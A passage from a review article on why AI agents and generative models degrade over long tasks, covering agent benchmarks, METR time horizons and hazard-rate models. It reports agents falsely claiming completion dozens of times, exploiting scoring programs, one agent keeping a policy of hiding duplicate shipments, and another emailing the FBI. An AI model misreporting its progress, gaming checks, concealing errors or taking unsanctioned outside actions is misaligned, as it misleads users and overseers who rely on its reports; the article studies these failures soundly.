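The partial scores are less bleak. The average rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. Even among runs that never reached a solution, every model's average was higher after three hours than after one. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. These runs were mostly on games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin earlier work. Most of the failures therefore look more like unfinished work than like the collapses in *Vending-Bench*.

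Some of the unfinished runs might have succeeded with more time. Half of all successful runs took longer than 57 minutes, and 21% of solutions came in the third hour. But some of these solutions came late partly because the models were slow. Hunyuan hy4 took 141 seconds per step, so it often solved tasks late even though it needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found almost no additional solutions in the second and third hours.

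Those later hours were also the most expensive. The table compares each hour's share of spending with its share of solutions. The last row shows what spending would be if an agent worked at a constant speed, added the same amount to its history at every step, and sent the whole history back to the model each time. Total cost would then grow with the square of the number of steps.

| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
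|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Spending | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Spending if cost grows with the square | 11% | 33% | 56% |

Measured costs rose roughly in line with the simple calculation, which suggests that rereading the history caused most of the increase. A solution found in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one found in the first. Li and colleagues ignored the discounts that providers offer for repeated text, so the actual difference would be smaller. Unsolved tasks accounted for between 83% and 99% of each model's spending. GPT-6 Astra averaged $664 per failed task and $101 per solved task.

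Agents very often claimed to have finished when they had not. After each claim, the harness checked the work and, if the agent was wrong, prompted it to continue. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after 7 minutes, although its median solution took 24 minutes. In its unsolved runs, it claimed to have finished an average of 24 times, compared with 58 for MiniMax M3. Overall, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed.

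A single failed run could produce dozens of false claims, so that figure doesn't mean that 92% of runs ended with one. A false claim also had little consequence for the agents here, so some of them may have used it to check their work. Outside the test, an agent's first claim would often end the job, and a user without a checker might accept it.

Repetition was a less reliable sign of trouble. Runs with long streaks of the same command tended to score lower. But in the first 40 steps of longer runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol still came second overall. Repetition can also be a normal part of programming, since programmers rerun the same test after each change. Among failed runs that used all three hours, repetition didn't reliably distinguish near-successes from runs that achieved little.

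The hardest work was finding and fixing faults in existing analyses. Of the 77 tasks, 24 were not solved by any model, and half of those involved this kind of repair. In a long analysis, an agent has to find silent errors that other steps may already depend on.

### Damage that stays in the code

Code can pass its tests while becoming harder to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking agents to keep adding features to their own programs. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then extends the tool to support two more languages, search by code structure, fix what it finds, and finally support another three languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python alone may have to rewrite much of it later.

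The benchmark has 36 problems, split into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new conversation with the existing code and the new requirements, but no record of how it wrote the code. Because earlier conversations don't carry over, any decline must come from the existing code or from harder requirements.

Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion, the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complicated. They first gave each function a mass:

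mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20, 100 lines and a mass of 200, and ten functions with a complexity of 4, 25 lines each and a combined mass of 200. The program's erosion is 50%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 extended the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, repeating almost the same code for each of seven options. Duplicated or needlessly wordy code also increased in about three-quarters of attempts. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 programs published by people. Erosion rose over time in only 53% of the human projects.

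Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that agents' code eroded five times as fast as human code. The comparison is rough because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while almost any amount of work can happen between two sampled versions of a human project.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5, the best, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, and every test for the newest feature at 28.1%. The difference comes from earlier requirements that the agent had never met or had later broken.

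But erosion may not be what makes the agents fail. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code lowered its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If complicated code were the main obstacle, cleaner code should have helped. Erosion may still matter in problems with many more checkpoints than the three to eight tested here.

The instruction also had little effect on how fast code got worse, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved over time. In the linear drift model, the instruction mostly lowered the starting error without reducing the error added at each step. Agents that began with better code would therefore still end up with bad code if they worked on it long enough.

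### Separating steps from context

The number of steps and the length of the history usually grow together, so it is hard to tell which one causes an agent to fail. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tried to separate them by giving nine models the same operations in three ways. In the natural version, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the full history. In the compressed version, it also received one instruction per turn, but saw only recent turns and a record of the current state. In the padded version, it received all the instructions in a single message.

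The tasks were simple and artificial, such as updating account balances or applying a series of edits to a short text. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history, about 50% with the compressed history, and 33% with a single message. The difference between the full history and the single message was not statistically significant. If two agents both complete 80% of two-step tasks, then at these rates the one with the full history would complete about 41% of 32-step tasks, and the one with the compressed history about 20%.

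Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. But cutting the history also removes information that the model could use to check or correct its work, so a worse result does not prove that long contexts are harmless. A fairer test would add irrelevant text while keeping the steps and the useful information the same. Serval's ledger experiment included such a test, and the irrelevant text made performance worse.

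Mittal also argues that success follows p^t, the formula for a constant step accuracy. That formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it fits poorly on the most realistic task, in which the agent has to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one item at a time. If step accuracy is constant, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at 8.

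| Model | 8 steps | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |

The three strongest models failed much faster than the formula predicts. Two small models did better at 16 steps than at 8, which is hard to explain except by chance or a problem with the test. All the success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attempts. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near perfect at two steps, but the results show only seven, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 20% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

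The study's forecasts for longer tasks contain a larger mistake. Mittal reports an average step accuracy of 0.61 and uses it to project a success rate of 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. No single step accuracy could produce both forecasts, since 42% at 8 steps requires about 0.90 and 24% at 100 steps about 0.986. Mittal may have averaged separate projections for each model and task, which would make the decline look slower, but the forecasts would then not describe any one agent.

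The models are also too old and small to represent agents in late 2026. The commercial ones were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. That they failed at sixteen steps has little bearing on models that now work through thousands of messages in *Vending-Bench 2*. The comparison of full and compressed histories is more useful, because any agent can lose information when its harness shortens the history.

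### What a harness can repair

A harness can restart an agent, shorten its history, store notes or test its work. Each of these helps with some failures and can make others worse.

**Summaries** save money and keep a long task within the context window. They matter most late in a run, when the model would otherwise reread hours of history at every step. But a summary can leave out something the agent needs later, or change it slightly with each rewrite, as happened to the birth year in Wan and Chen's novel. Mittal's compressed histories made performance fall faster with length. But dropping old turns helped on the running-sum task, because that task needs only the latest total. The designer of a harness therefore has to know what the agent will need, which is much easier when the agent is keeping a running sum than when it is running a business.

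**External notes** address lost state if the agent reads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries but didn't read them, so they were no help when it forgot something, though writing them may have helped it reason at the time. The person who played *Vending-Bench* wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers and used them later. The clearest measured benefit comes from Serval's reminders, which corrected the count in every run. In the vending business, the equivalent would be a harness that shows the agent the real stock and the status of every order each morning, so it never has to guess whether a delivery has arrived.

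Notes also preserve any bad decisions the agent writes down. Grok 4.7 could still read its policy of hiding duplicate shipments long after the original reasoning had left the model's context.

Tests catch premature claims of completion. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the checker let GPT-6 Astra keep working after it falsely claimed to be finished, when its runs might otherwise have ended. Li and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without the checker, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A test can also reveal a failure without helping the agent fix it, as in Astra's unsolved runs, where the checker rejected 24 claims per run.

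Visible tests might have helped in *SlopCodeBench* too. At about 26 of the 196 checkpoints, GPT-5.5's newest feature worked but the program failed a test of an earlier one. Orlanski and colleagues hid the tests to avoid giving away how to design the program. If the agent had been shown the tests of earlier features, it would have known when a change broke something. This would not have stopped the code from becoming more complicated, because complicated code can still pass.

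**Fresh restarts** are a natural remedy for repeated error because they clear the agent's mistakes from its context. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that small coding models did better when they couldn't see their own failed program. A restart might also have ended o3-mini's 1,300 messages of imaginary commands. The harness's reminder to use its tools never worked, and it left all the failed attempts in context.

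But a restart clears only the conversation, leaving the agent's files and past actions in place. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* started a new conversation at every checkpoint, and their code still got worse because they inherited the earlier files. Restarting Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not have withdrawn its emails to the FBI, and could have caused a new failure if the agent no longer knew which goods it had ordered. MAKER could restart at every move because its prompt held the complete state of the puzzle. An agent partway through running a business or writing a large program has no complete record, so the quality of its notes limits how well a restart can work.

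## How fast are agents' time horizons growing?

Tests such as *Vending-Bench* and *SlopCodeBench* use different scores, so nobody can plot their results on one curve. METR's time horizon puts agents from different years on a common scale, the time a skilled person needs for the tasks an agent can do. In November 2026, METR estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any single model. Neither measure directly shows whether agents fail because their errors compound.

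### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks that a program can score as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete them as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks have such estimates in the 228-task version that METR introduced in January 2026.

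The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

METR then connects a model to a harness and runs it several times on each task. Its methods page gives six runs per task, though a March analysis of its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) gives eight as typical. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program, and correct those scores.

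The last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours. If β is 1, it succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the figures are 67% and 33%. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

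t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon of this model is one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so a change at one end also moves the other. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on tasks near its 20% horizon. In the March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to nine hours when METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which kept it above 50% for longer. After the change, its 80% horizon rose, as expected, and almost doubled to over two hours.

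### From one hour to 27

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over six years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of about an hour but reliably completed only tasks of up to a few minutes.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows the doubling time in days on the old and new tasks. The new estimate for the period since 2019 still uses the old results for the three earliest models.

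| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Time horizons have grown faster in recent years on both the old and new sets of tasks. But changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty levels.

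This version soon became too easy for the models too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were still too hard for the model, so the data could barely distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

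METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the slower rate, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed. The new doubling time, about 110 days, falls between January's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it doesn't show that growth sped up during 2026.

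The update also included tasks that are harder to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

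One likely reason for the gap is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Training a model to choose a good research direction is harder when it takes months to find out whether the choice was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same coverage, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

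The 27-hour figure therefore applies to well-specified work that can be tested automatically. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score.

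### Why the growth rate is firmer than the level

The most basic problem is that task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates in its March analysis that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task that METR lists as eight hours could plausibly take a typical professional three hours or 24 hours.

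These errors may not cancel out. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest estimates, which makes the best models' horizons too long. METR tried to estimate this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

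The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR tried 11 alternatives, including other S-shaped curves and a simple rolling average. The reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

A few tasks can affect the estimate even more. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems where the model did unusually well, including one that it solved every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Having seen the answers in training could explain such results, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

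These uncertainties have much less effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while treating human times as uncertain. The writer, who posts under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved much more:

- *Uncertain human times.* Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
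- *Failed human attempts.* Taking these into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A person who gives up on a task after ten hours would presumably have needed longer than ten hours to finish it, so ignoring failures makes tasks look too short.
- *A systematic error.* If all the timings were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

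Misjudging all task lengths by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, because doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles too, but the doubling time stays the same. With an uncertainty of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

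An error that changes with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would take an average professional longer than METR estimated, and METR would be underestimating the best models' time horizons and how fast time horizons are growing.

A doubling may also require different gains in ability at different horizon lengths. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the time the task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models with horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range would have gained several doublings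 from a modest improvement in ability. This may have made growth look unusually fast while the best models' horizons were measured in minutes, but it cannot explain the growth from one hour to many.

Past growth in agents' time horizons is well established, but it doesn't determine how fast they will grow from here. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four plausible growth curves fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts.

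### A half-life for agents

If errors compound as the formula p^t assumes, success should fall exponentially as tasks get longer. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's original data roughly fit this pattern. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not yet failed, it is equally likely to fail during each minute that the task would take a person. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life.

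An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would complete 25% of 54-hour tasks and 12.5% of 81-hour tasks. However much of a task it had already completed, it would have a 50% chance of completing the next 27 hours' worth without failing. Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard rate to change, using the Weibull distribution, which researchers often use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. With H as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

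S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/H)^k)

The shape, k, determines how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard grows with time, as for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls. For example, with a k of 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. The leading models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for the people in METR's data. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton concluded that agents do not accumulate errors and get worse as they work, and that people may correct their own errors better than agents do.

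This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate. He explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that he was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The k values for individual models are less dependable. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because it was excellent at the 50% level but only average at 80%. Its estimate was similar to those of other models, which puzzled him, and he suggested that noise in the limited data might be responsible.

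METR's March analysis gives another reason to think that the curve's shape has changed little. Of the curves METR tried, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted held-out results. On that curve, the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, so the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

### What half the time implies for 99% of the time

Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. Both describe tasks near the 50% horizon well. Their predictions differ for very short and very long tasks, where there are few failures or few successes.

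The table applies several curves to a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time. The table is only an illustration, because the shape of the newest models' curve is unknown. The logistic curve in the last row is as steep at 50% success as the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 270-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
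| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |
| Logistic | 5.1 hours | 6.5 minutes | 13% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two, and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 17. A falling hazard raises the success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones, because more of the risk comes at the start. Even under the most favourable curve here, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a professional more than three working days is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 23 minutes.

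The gap was even wider in Ord's comparison of the curves fitted to METR's data, where the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve did. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but considers the true 99% horizons very uncertain.

To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need many more short tasks. A few broken ones could ruin the result, because a task that no one can pass counts as a failure for every model. That matters little at 50% but a great deal at 99%. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the others, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike, but we can't infer from this how short 99% horizons are today.

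### When a falling hazard comes from a mix of tasks

Hamilton's fit does not show that agents improve as they work. METR scores each run only at the end, so its data don't show when an agent made the mistake that ruined its work. The estimated hazard rate comes from comparing success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. A mix of easy and hard tasks makes success fall more slowly than p^t predicts, so the estimated hazard rate can fall even if the agent's chance of failing stays constant within each task.

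Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks have a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a rate of 2 per hour. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at about 90% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds at 67% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 34% overall. A single constant hazard rate that matched the one-hour result would predict 0.52^4, or 7%, on four-hour tasks.

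The agent is no less likely to fail in its fourth hour than in its first. Assuming that all the tasks are alike makes the hazard rate appear to fall from about 1 per hour on the shortest tasks to about 0.1 per hour at four hours, which could wrongly suggest that an agent becomes more reliable after the first hour.

A Weibull curve through these two success rates has a k of 0.37, the same value that Hamilton found for people. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a mix of just two kinds of task can produce a hazard that falls as steeply as the human one. Variation among people could also explain the gap between people and models. The people METR hired differ in skill and experience, whereas every run of a model uses the same model. Greater variation would lower the people's k even if they were no better at correcting mistakes.

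Agents may still recover from errors, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did when it reread its delivery email in *Vending-Bench*. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to follow individual runs and record when agents make errors and when they recover.

### Length as a sign of difficulty

Longer tasks may also fail more often simply because they tend to be harder. A task that takes a professional 20 hours may contain one problem that the model cannot solve, and the number of steps around it would then make no difference. METR's logistic formula fits this interpretation well. Multiplying its top and bottom by h^β gives:

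p = h^β / (h^β + t^β)

This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner of a match from the two players' strengths. Here the players are the AI, with strength h^β, and the task, with strength t^β. The formula doesn't describe a sequence of steps, so it can fit the data even if errors don't compound.

Nguyen and Fithian separate a task's difficulty from its length. They use item-response theory, a set of methods developed for exams, to estimate each AI's ability and each task's difficulty from which AIs solved which tasks. The time humans take on a task predicted its difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. But Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on tasks about understanding videos, human time had little to do with whether AIs succeeded.

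Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities, rescaled to the same range as METR's time horizons. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's curve may therefore track general ability at software tasks more closely than the length of task a model can handle.

Repeated runs provide the best evidence that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent, even chance of success, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

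In METR's data, an AI's repeated runs at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. This happens for 83% of the pairs of AI and task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that it would happen for about 60% if success depended only on the AI and the length of the task.

These results rule out a single hazard rate for all tasks, but not compounding within tasks. In the earlier example, the agent fails at more than 99.9% of the hard four-hour tasks, so repeated runs would nearly always agree. Yet it fails because a constant risk builds up over the four hours. If someone broke these tasks into ten-minute pieces with a reliable check after each, the agent would complete about 72% of the pieces on the first attempt and could retry the others.

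The distinction affects how much a harness can achieve by running an agent several times with a checker that can recognise a correct solution. If each attempt at a horizon-length task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve 98% of such tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, six attempts at the whole task would solve only about two-thirds, since GPT-5 failed the remaining third every time. Repeated sampling worked for MAKER because its model could already make each move of the puzzle.

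## Is it one bottleneck or several?

GPT-5 succeeded every time on some tasks near its time horizon and failed every time on others, which suggests that agents often fail because part of a task is too hard for them. A video model whose colours slowly oversaturate seems to have a different problem. Yet both do worse as length increases, and someone who says that video, text and agents share a bottleneck could mean any of three things:

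- *Shared form.* The same equations describe how errors grow in all three.
- *Shared cause.* The same weakness inside the systems produces the errors, so whatever fixes it in one should help the others.
- *Shared progress.* The three improve together, for whatever reason, so progress in one predicts progress in the others.

Developers looking for a remedy need a shared cause. Forecasters need only shared progress.

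### Shared form

Researchers already use the same mathematics in all three areas. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025) treats a video model as a learner copying an expert. In its analysis, small errors at each step add up linearly on average and quadratically in the worst case, the εT² bound from imitation learning. Jiang and colleagues describe exposure bias in text and compounding error in imitation learning as the same mismatch.

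Errors can pass between text and images inside one model. *LatentUMM* (2026) had a model turn a description into an image, describe that image, make a new image from the new description, and so on. It measured the error after T conversions as 1 − Sim(z(0), z(T)), where z is the model's internal representation of the content and Sim is the similarity between two representations. Across 1,000 examples, the average error rose steadily with T. But a caption always leaves out some detail, so the test can't separate errors that build on earlier errors from detail lost in each new caption.

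A shared equation is weak evidence of a shared bottleneck. The Weibull distribution that Hamilton fitted to agents, for example, also describes how long car parts last. The εT² bound is only an upper limit, and real systems fall below it in different ways. Accuracy on repetitive text tasks can fall faster than p^t predicts, while GPT-5's score on patients' follow-up questions dropped once and then roughly levelled off. In Chang and colleagues' baseline, video quality fell by a similar amount every half-minute.

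Even two identical curves could have different causes. In Jiang and colleagues' example with coin flips and a rare prompt, error grows with length even though no token depends on an earlier one.

### Shared cause

The table compares the three kinds of system on what output they reuse as input, how well they can detect and undo errors, and whether they lose coherence because of the number of steps or because of memory.

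| | Video | Long text | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed back | Frames with slight damage | The model's own words | The model's own actions and notes, plus results from outside |
| Detecting errors | Only by comparison with stored images or by another model's judgement | Certain in formal proofs, hard in stories | Error messages and tests catch some errors, but many are silent |
| Undoing errors | Possible until a viewer sees the frame | Possible by rewriting or correcting later | Possible for most files, often impossible for payments and emails |
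| Steps or memory | Steps damage the image, and limited memory loses places and people | Both, depending on the task | Lost state and hard steps, with little sign that a full context is to blame |

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from experiments that gave a system a history with fewer errors. The largest models stayed accurate on the running sum when their earlier answers were correct, and the scenes Yang and colleagues generated degraded less when clean frames stayed in the window. In both cases, the model had been basing its next output on its own errors. The evidence for agents is more limited because it comes mainly from small coding models.

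Video and language models also make different kinds of errors. Video models pass on slightly damaged pictures, so quality drops a little each time, as in a photocopy of a photocopy. Po and colleagues describe the damage as subtle and spread across many dimensions at once, such as excess colour, lost texture and fading motion. A language model has to choose a whole token, so a slight error in its probabilities disappears unless it changes the choice. This may explain why a video of a motionless room can degrade, whereas Qwen3-8B counted 400 records without a mistake until someone altered its history.

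Agents differ from video and text models because they receive new information from outside. Gemini 2.0 Flash rescued its vending business by rereading an email it had received. A video model that has lost all record of a room has no outside source to check. But its errors harm only the video, whereas an agent can act on its errors, for example by emailing the FBI. A video system that isn't interactive can also discard a bad segment before anyone sees it.

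Memory also matters more for some failures than for others. Better memory would directly fix errors such as a video model having to invent a face that is missing from its memory. But a full context did little to explain when agents' businesses failed, and self-conditioning occurs even while the whole history is still in the context.

Video, text and agent models therefore share a tendency to continue their own errors. This tendency accounts for much of the drift in video and some failures in text, but probably for a smaller share of agents' failures. Many of those come from a wrong belief about the world or a step the agent can't do.

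### Which remedies carry over

Training on a model's own output has spread furthest. It began in imitation learning with DAgger, and Po and colleagues adapted it to video. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) similarly trains a video model on histories that contain simulated versions of the model's errors. Reinforcement learning trains language models and agents on their own attempts.

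The idea carried over between fields, but each field had to find its own source of corrections to train on. DAgger gets them from an expert, BAgger from reversed videos, and reinforcement learning usually has only a score.

All three also have external checks, but these vary widely in strength. Lean determines whether a proof step is valid. A test suite shows whether a program behaves correctly in the cases it covers. A2RD, the video system that checks each segment before saving it, relies on another AI model that can misjudge the images it checks.

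Better memory means reference images for video, records of characters for novels, and notes for agents. All three have the same drawback, because they preserve mistakes along with facts, such as a damaged frame, a bishop's wrong name or an agent's bad policy.

Thinking before answering has only a weak counterpart in video. In the running-sum task, models could go back to the original numbers, but a video model generating a room has no original to check against. Although a system can plan its scenes in words, as A2RD does, a written plan doesn't specify the exact pattern of the wallpaper. Denoising revises each chunk many times, but never after the chunk is finished.

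Running tests has the same difficulty. A program can check a calculation against the required answer, but it has no required answer for what should be behind a door that the model has just generated.

A remedy that works everywhere doesn't prove a shared cause, just as backups protect a company from both fire and theft, which have different causes. Some remedies also work outside the model. According to Chen and colleagues, the harness often limits an agent, and the same model completes longer tasks in a better one. An improved harness for programming would not help a video model.

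### Models that both generate and act

A direct test of a shared cause would be to reduce the drift in a model's video and check whether the same model gets better at long tasks. Robotics comes closest to this. Some robots use a video model to predict what their cameras would see after each of several possible action sequences, and then choose the most promising one.

*GroundedDream* (2026) trained such a video model partly on its own rollouts. This improved its predictions and its ability to rank sequences of actions by how well they would work. Correcting several consecutive chunks of video together worked better than correcting each chunk separately, which suggests that consistency over time was part of the benefit. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that drift matters here because small prediction errors can accumulate and ruin a robot's control if the robot keeps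 acting on generated futures.

This shows that coherent video helps a system that makes decisions by watching video, but not that the same training would help an agent write software or run a shop.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video models as aids to agents in simulated environments. In one task, an agent had to identify objects that were partly hidden or seen from odd angles. Predictions from the video model Runway Gen4 raised its success rate from 50.3% to 64.8% and reduced the number of steps it needed. Across models, how closely the video followed the agent's intended actions mattered more to success than visual quality.

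In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 14 models on video quality and tested some of them on robot tasks. Overall video quality correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, but at only 0.36 with success at planning a robot's actions. They conclude that there is a significant gap between how good a model's video looks and how useful the model is.

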